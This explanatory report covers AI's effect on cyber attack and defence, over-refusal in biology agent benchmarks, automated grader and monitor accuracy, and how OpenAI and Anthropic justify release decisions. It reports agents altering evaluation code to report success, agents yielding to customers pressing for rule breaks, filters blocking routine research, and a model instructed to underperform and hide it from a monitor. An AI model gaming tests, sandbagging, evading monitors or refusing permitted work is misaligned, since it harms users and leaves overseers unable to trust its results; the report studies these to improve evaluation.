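Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his main reason, which is that an attack has a clear measure of success, which suits automated tools, while defensive work often has none. Defenders also have to act on live systems. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

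This argument applies more to running a company's defences than to repairing code, because developers can test a repair before releasing it. Chismon still supports some defensive uses of AI. He recommends that organisations start with low-risk ones, such as summarising threat reports, and the NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

Code repair is limited instead by how many people can check what AI finds. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for PHP's core, and someone has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). According to Whittaker, reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. AI could help with the checking, but Shi and colleagues found that some AI patches only hid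 the symptom, and they advise treating such patches as candidates for review.

A model that finds twice as many flaws will not double the protection if the same few people have to deal with them. Attackers don't have to wait for all those flaws to be dealt with, since one usable flaw may be enough. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, argues for sustained investment because releasing fixes is only the beginning.

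On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining automated hacking tools, built for authorised security tests, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but were easy to detect. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the tools exploited were new and that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

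This is direct evidence that attackers have adopted AI, which earlier studies of phishing lacked. It is also compatible with the report three weeks earlier that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not led to a similar rise in exploitation, because the attackers were using old weaknesses. The NCSC's examples, a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, are mistakes in how an organisation set up its systems, which patches to Linux would not fix.

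The balance between attack and defence probably depends on the target. Widely used software with enough maintainers and quick updates may well become safer, while organisations that neglect basic security are already becoming less safe. A single global figure would hide this difference. An analyst also could not put "a marked rise" into a risk model, because it is not a number.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

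Safeguards that stop attackers can also stop defenders and researchers. CWE-bench counts an attempt as a failure if the AI company's filter blocks it, so its scores measure the help a defender can get rather than the model's full ability.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measures how often AI agents refuse routine and hazardous biology tasks. Experts wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional ones that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

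LatchBio attributes the refusals to safeguards reacting to words instead of the underlying biology. Routine tasks contained many terms such as "pathogen", which the hazardous ones avoided. Combinations that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Most refusals came from filters outside the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

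The hazards in the test were deliberately disguised to make them hard for the filters to detect, so less careful attackers might be easier to catch. The routine tasks were not a random sample of biologists' work, so the 74% does not mean that the strictest system would block three-quarters of that work. But the results show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of protection.

Letting models judge the risk themselves may work better. When LatchBio asked models to decide whether a task was acceptable instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. LatchBio calls this small gain preliminary because the filters left few decisions to the models.

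A full comparison of release conditions would include the value of the work that safeguards prevent. Anterola and colleagues' multipliers for filters and vetting reflect only the reduction in harm, and LatchBio's refusal rates don't measure how much each blocked task was worth.

### Do any estimates subtract the benefit?

The cyber damage estimates from SaferAI, Anterola and colleagues, and GovAI do not subtract the harm that defenders prevent with AI. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant in SaferAI's models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They add that the models could readily include defenders' responses, which would presumably lower the chance that an attack succeeds.

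Their choice was reasonable for a first estimate, and the NCSC's report fits their expectation. It is harder to defend for longer forecasts, because defenders will still adopt the capability, only more slowly. A one-time correction would not be enough, since attackers adapt too. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group that used to both steal and lock its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it, which makes a defence against locking less valuable.

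GovAI's worm study comes closest to estimating defensive benefit. Its risk model has no separate term for defenders' use of AI, but its survey included a question about giving defenders a model four months early. The answers are opinions about one hypothetical policy, and GovAI did not turn them into an estimate of net damage.

To subtract the benefit properly, an analyst would need to know which repaired flaws would otherwise have led to successful attacks, and how much damage those attacks would have done. Counting patches would greatly overstate the benefit if attackers would never have used most of the flaws. It would also give a minor bug the same weight as the flaws in PHP.

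## How far can automated failure detection stand in for risk?

Nobody can read everything an AI system does in a large test, so a program or another AI model usually checks the results for failures. OpenAI's deployment simulations, for instance, use AI graders to produce both the forecast failure rate and the real rate it is compared with. A measured failure rate is therefore a rate of detected failures. It will be too low if the detector misses many failures and too high if it flags a lot of acceptable work.

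### Four kinds of detector

A **unit test** is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks what it does. An **end-state check** compares the final contents of a database or file system with the expected result. An **AI grader** is a language model that judges a reply or a code change against written instructions (a rubric). A **log monitor**, often a language model, reads the record of an agent's actions and sometimes its reasoning.

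All four can miss a real failure (a false negative) or raise a false alarm (a false positive).

| Detector | How it can miss a failure | How it can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The tests cover only part of the requested feature | The tests require a detail that the task never mentioned |
| End-state check | The agent reached the right result in a harmful or dishonest way | The answer key is wrong |
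| AI grader | The rubric has no category for the problem | The grader treats an ambiguous case as a fault |
| Log monitor | The monitor judges an action without considering earlier ones | The monitor mistakes a routine action for a violation |

Coding benchmarks often reverse the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" because they count a pass, rather than a detected failure, as a positive. For example, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" for a wrong solution that the tests accept. Calling this a "missed failure", and the rejection of a correct solution a "false alarm", avoids the confusion.

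### Correcting for grader error

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its **sensitivity** is the share of real failures that it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of acceptable results that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they determine the rate a grader reports:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

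The first part consists of real failures that the grader catches, and the second of false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and is standard in epidemiology:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applies the correction to a search for security flaws in "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. An automatic classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills as vulnerable. In a validation set of 200, it had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills (82.5%) and cleared 129 of the 137 safe ones (94.2%). The corrected rate is:

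(0.261 + 0.942 − 1) ÷ (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.265

The correction barely changes the result because the grader missed about as many flaws as it wrongly reported. A grader with a different balance of errors could give a very inaccurate estimate, and only a sample with reliable labels can show whether it does.

The correction works only if the grader flags real failures at a higher rate than acceptable results (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). When the two rates are close, the formula divides by a number near zero. This makes the estimate unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

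The formula also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on all the material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. Some pairs came from two human reviewers, and the labelled sample had no pairs of this kind. The paper describes the assumption that the grader's error rates also apply to these pairs as plausible but untested.

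This assumption is especially doubtful in risk estimates, because the most dangerous cases may be the hardest to recognise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that if a grader makes more mistakes on high-risk or widely seen content, both the measured rate and its correction can be wrong. Choosing the labelled sample by the same random procedure as the main sample, and weighting it the same way, addresses this problem.

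### Passing the tests and doing good work

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, was long a standard test of coding ability. A model has to fix each problem so that the code passes tests hidden from it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

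The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One problem's tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned, which caused many correct solutions to fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. These percentages apply only to the audited problems, which OpenAI had chosen because a strong model had trouble solving them, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

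These flaws make scores too low, but OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had evidently seen some of the problems in training, which could make scores too high. For those problems, the models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In some, the tests check too little to catch incomplete fixes.

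Code that passes good tests may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them whether a person or an AI model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or not solving the problem.

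Maintainers are also an imperfect standard. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the test pass rate was still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate.

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

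False alarms were rare in METR's study. Of the 27 problems with patches that had failed the tests, maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI probably found many more faulty tests because it looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is a likely reason for repeated failure.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, created FrontierCode to measure whether maintainers would accept a model's code. Maintainers write the tasks and the grading criteria, which combine unit tests, AI graders and limits on how much code may change. One automated check runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, because tests that pass there don't detect the fault. To find grading errors, each task's author tries to get a wrong solution accepted and writes a valid alternative to see whether the grader rejects it.

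Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has stricter criteria, with more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and a related place has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The table shows some scores from the October launch.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
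| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Kimi K3 was about ten points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version and almost 28 points behind on the new one. The new tasks also require larger changes, so stricter grading explains only part of the drop. The scores are weighted totals of many criteria, so a score of 45.5% does not mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's changes.

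### What the logs show

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how the agent reached it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from prominent agent benchmarks for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and compared their findings with reports from METR, AISI and other evaluators.

Some scores were too high because agents had looked up the answers online or changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Others were too low because of faults in the test environment. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. The logs also contained harmful actions that would not be visible in a final score, such as charging or refunding customers more than twice the correct amount.

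Kirgis and colleagues then studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They found flaws in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed the flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

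Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing the flawed ones was bound to raise the average score. But they checked each task by hand, and the flaws they describe could cause a correct agent to fail.

In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is large enough to worry a company deploying an agent that customers will argue with.

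People cannot read every log of a large evaluation. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling some at random and choosing others strategically, such as runs that barely passed or failed, runs with tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. The strategically chosen logs help find problems, but they can't be used directly to estimate how common those problems are.

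One objection to automating this work is that the AI models reading the logs need checking too, so automation replaces one checking problem with another. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task. They still want people to validate the models' labels on logs that were not used to write the rubric. The accuracy needed depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, false alarms matter less because people can check the few flagged cases, while missing a real case could be very harmful.

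### Harms that no single step reveals

A monitor can examine every action and still miss a violation that depends on what happened earlier. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fills in a review form for a marketing partner. Submitting the form is a routine step that breaks the company's policy only if the agent has combined customers' identifying details with their purchase histories.

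Cong and colleagues found few cases of this kind in earlier benchmarks, in most of which the evidence is visible in a single output or action, or in a recognisable pattern of steps. They therefore wrote 100 workflows that end in a violation and paired each with a harmless version ending in the same action. A grader that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations. A grader caught 96% when it also received the earlier steps and the relevant records and had to work out the state of the workflow first.

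Even with access to the earlier steps, a rule-based safeguard that did not work out the current state let through 92% of the violations. GuardAgent, the best existing safeguard in the comparison, let through 39%.

Cong and colleagues deliberately built cases in which no single action reveals the violation, so the 9% does not estimate what a simple monitor would catch in an ordinary company. On 24 control tasks where the final action was visibly wrong, both graders caught every violation. The experiment shows that this blind spot exists, but measuring how much it matters requires a study of real work.

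Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent that an online retailer had deployed. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and 8% of outcomes violated policy by the conventional measure. By the researchers' own measure, "residual risk", the figure was 61%. Residual risk counts actions that would break policy given the state of the workflow, even if they haven't yet caused damage. One example is adding a campaign draft that contains internal prices to an outside marketing platform.

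Cong and colleagues replayed the flagged actions in an isolated copy of the system and counted only those that produced a violation there. This makes the gap between 8% and 61% hard to attribute to grader error. They define residual risk as a share of risky workflows, so the 61% figure does not cover everything the agent did. The audit measured policy violations but did not estimate how much harm they would cause.

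### AI graders against human labels

A direct way to find a grader's errors is to have people label the same material. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five* for an ordering agent used by food and drink companies in South-East Asia. In one batch of 100 generated test conversations, the automatic quality check passed every conversation, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people identified.

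The cause was mostly poor design. An AI grader scored each conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The check that could block a release did not use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected bugs in 125. Of these, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, and the grader filed 113 of them under brand tone because the rubric had no better category.

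The zero is therefore poor evidence that AI graders cannot recognise such defects, but it does show that a reported failure rate depends on every stage between noticing a problem and recording it. The correction for grader error gives no estimate here, because a check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, which makes the correction's numerator and denominator both zero. Where the check did flag some failures, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true rate was three to six times the reported rate.

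The check was also worse at catching problems that required more context, such as errors that developed over several messages, than at catching an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. In one test, a customer with drinks already in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway. A reader cannot tell from the final reply alone whether the agent handled this safely.

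Other graders have come much closer to human judgement. In a check of 148 items from LatentRiskBench, the main AI grader caught 92% of the violations that depended on earlier steps and cleared 92% of the harmless cases. On simpler tasks, it caught every violation but cleared only 73% of the harmless cases.

Kirgis and colleagues compared two AI graders with their own manual search for flawed τ-Bench tasks and with a separate manual review by a team at Amazon.

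| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Share of flagged tasks that were flawed | Share of flawed tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The AI graders found more of the flaws than the Amazon team but raised more false alarms. The reference labels may favour the graders slightly, because Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after an automatic search had produced a first list.

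Adding a second AI grader does not necessarily remove the errors of the first. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged the same 29 tasks, but the manual search found only 25 flawed ones, so the two models must have shared at least four false alarms. They may have shared them because the tasks were ambiguous, or because language models tend to make similar mistakes.

A shared blind spot is more dangerous when it makes graders miss failures, because the grader will pass the same errors that the model makes. Cong and colleagues compared their main grader with human labels and repeated the detection test with models from several companies, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a bias shared by language models. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human reviewers chose overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for a process based on AI agents.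 The agents may have missed flaws that let bad code pass.

A grader's blind spots also limit the reuse of a correction for its errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that an analyst can apply one set of grader error rates to several models only if the grader is equally accurate on all of them. A new model may fail in ways the old labelled sample did not contain. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so error rates measured on older models may be too low for newer ones.

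### What automated detection does well

Automated detection can check far more work than people could read. The state-based grader in LatentRiskBench cost $0.0028 per action and typically took less than half a second. A company could run it before every action with outside effects and check less important actions later.

A detector can also apply the same standard to each new version of a system. Zhang and colleagues recommend automated grading to catch known problems that return, alongside human review to find new ones. OpenAI says AI graders now also help find flaws in benchmarks, on a scale that people could not previously manage.

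Comparisons between models can be useful even if the measured rates are wrong. If a detector misses the same share of each model's failures and raises few false alarms, the model with more flagged failures probably has more failures. Despite the gap it found, METR does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models. But such comparisons can mislead. In METR's study, GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models' code, and the unit tests did not measure that difference.

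### What an accurate failure rate leaves out

Even a perfect detector would count failures without weighing their severity. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails a task by making a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project. Some failures in FrontierCode do no immediate harm. Claude Opus 4.8 failed one task because its code could cause trouble after a later change, even though the warning messages it wrote appeared correctly on the screen. An analyst therefore needs to know how severe each kind of failure is, but a single failure rate combines all kinds.

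These tests also don't measure exposure, because their designers decide how often each situation occurs. LatentRiskBench divides its violations evenly among four causes, such as a missing approval or the wrong recipient, and no company's work will have exactly that mix. τ-Bench has a fixed number of customers who push for exceptions, while a real airline may face many more once people learn that the agent gives in.

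A failure's consequences depend on what happens next. If someone notices the internal prices in the marketing draft before the campaign goes out, the company may lose only a few minutes of work. If the draft reaches customers or competitors, the loss depends on what they do with the information, which the agent's log does not record.

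## How do developers use test results in release decisions, and have their judgements held up?

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can know how much harm its failures will cause. They mostly justify the decision with a written argument, rather than putting their test results into a risk model like SaferAI's. They use the results to conclude whether the model has reached a certain level of danger, and explain why the planned safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did this in 2026 when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Anthropic did it in its August risk report.

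### OpenAI's Critical rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had this level of ability. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold.

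Public benchmarks were weak evidence because Astra could partly rely on memory. In one ExploitBench task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI's own security experts ran tests that matched the wording of the threshold more closely. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, and told it to find unknown flaws and break in. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to gain higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

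These results show that Astra could attack real, well-protected software on its own, but not whether it could do so in "many" critical systems, as the first condition requires. In Irregular's outside tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

OpenAI therefore had to judge how many systems were enough and how well protected they had to be. It chose the stricter rating, which seems right because underrating such a model could do much more damage than overrating it. The rating has held up so far. AISI concluded in December that the Zero Energy results supported it for both Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

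### Where the cut-offs come from

OpenAI's biology ratings look more numerical because most of the tests have an "indicative threshold". For example, the threshold on a set of virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.8%. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, so OpenAI rated it High for biology as a precaution.

One of those three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, where the threshold was 80%, Astra scored 63.3% if refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% if they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure because a model that refuses may still know the answer. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but it means better safety training can make a model look more capable.

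For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI set preliminary thresholds on three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says setting them was difficult. Astra scored below all three, and below the threshold on an older test, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical. The thresholds are based on expert opinion about which scores should cause concern, not on a calculated probability of an attack.

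A rating below the threshold is also reliable only if the model didn't underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra missed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperformed on purpose in the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was doing so.

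### From the rating to the release

To decide which safeguards Astra needed, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a financial-system intrusion causing billions of dollars in losses. For each, it asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker would need. SaferAI's experts considered similar questions, but OpenAI's published account does not convert the answers into probabilities or expected losses. OpenAI also considered whether Astra might attack something without being asked.

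In response to the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted the model's files and added monitoring that can stop a task. It also limited advanced cybersecurity work to vetted users. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders.

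OpenAI's leadership then decided, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of the evidence is a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks without the other safeguards, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although OpenAI's own searches found some that it then had to address. But OpenAI does not specify how much remaining risk would be acceptable, so outsiders can see that the safeguards improved but cannot check whether they are sufficient.

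The Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in the framework, which required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. None of the models involved had that rating. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI's main mistake was assuming that internal testing needed less protection than public release.

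### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's risk reports cover its models as a group. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 to assess how much catastrophic risk its systems posed, given their abilities and safeguards. The second followed on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

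The conclusions are verbal ratings. Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, partly because its best tests of the relevant skills were saturated (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't by itself show whether the probability doubled or rose a hundredfold.

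One earlier judgement did not hold up. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. It later discovered that the classifiers had not been running on conversations with its contractors, a gap that lasted until April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of unprotected conversations at 133 million.

Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons in response to the discovery, ai.rud.is reports, but still put the risk no higher than "low". The gap may have done no harm, since contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon. A better capability test could not have revealed the error, because the error was about whether a safeguard was switched on. A risk estimate that includes a safeguard needs evidence that the safeguard is working everywhere the estimate assumes it is.

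### Was AI research already twice as fast?

Outsiders scrutinized the August report's treatment of automated research more closely. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged this made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

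The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the work, not from more computing power or other resources.

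Anthropic's private version of the report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

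METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and so disputed the report's account of research acceleration. These findings are compatible because faster research can be a warning of future danger before it makes catastrophe likely.

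METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as about 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, and a statement that the company is just under the limit could falsely reassure readers.

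In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic first stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, in an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without agreeing with her about its existing models.

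Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private report and much other data. But it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore compare the two conclusions but cannot judge for themselves which is better supported.

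Reviewers' access also varies between parts of the same report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic removed nothing from their review but had the right to block its publication.

### Do companies state how much risk they accept?

A company's judgements would be easier to check if it specified in advance how much risk it will tolerate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

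All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows the median score for each part of the assessment and the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found in the group.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
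|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even their best practices combined would score only 39%. This supports the view that the numbers are missing partly because of a scientific problem, and not just because companies refuse to commit themselves.

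Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's because it is worded in terms of expected harm. But outsiders can check whether a model has crossed such a threshold only if it specifies an amount of harm and a method for estimating that harm.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve subjective judgement and that written commitments may differ from what companies do. Most of them work at SaferAI, and the criteria follow a framework that SaferAI researchers helped to write, so the low scores partly measure how far companies' policies differ from their own recommendations. The assessment dates from December 2025, before Anthropic replaced the top-scoring policy.

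Vague wording matters more now that laws refer to these frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, called for risk tiers, which are levels of risk with a planned response to each.

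### Should risk tiers be numerical?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how risk tiers should work. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), defines tiers by expected harm. For instance, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 5% chance would not be. If safeguards could not bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the company should not deploy it.

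When companies state risks in numbers, people can compare companies and add up the risk that society accepts from all of them together. They can also see how much a safeguard is supposed to help, and whether it is supposed to make harm less likely or less severe. A company would have to raise its limit from 1% to 5% openly, whereas it could reinterpret "severe" without changing a word. In the dispute over Anthropic's report, METR could challenge the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" because it had a figure to compare with that phrase.

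The main objection is that the numbers may be worthless. Caputo and colleagues think the error bars are unacceptably large for some risks. The possible outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary so much that nobody can estimate their severity well, and damage to fundamental rights may not be measurable at all. A precise figure here would mislead readers about how little anyone knows. Koessler and colleagues warned that companies may also skew the numbers.

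Caputo and colleagues recommend that companies use numerical tiers for risks with enough data. For other risks, they recommend describing a set of representative scenarios and basing the tiers on how much of each scenario has come true, with capability thresholds as a last resort.

They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical tiers, because organisations already report incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. The expectation that small harms will come first fits the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attackers have so far mostly exploited known weaknesses. Their confidence in incident reporting now looks too optimistic, because GovAI found the data on losses to be poor. If numerical tiers are this hard to check even in cybersecurity, companies should not yet let a release depend on whether an estimate falls just above or just below a threshold.

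The estimates are still worth publishing, because a range with its assumptions gives critics something to correct, even if the decision rests on a capability threshold. Companies can't supply all the inputs themselves, since they know what their models can do but much less about who might misuse them. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as AISI provide that information. They also point out that governments have so far mostly left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.
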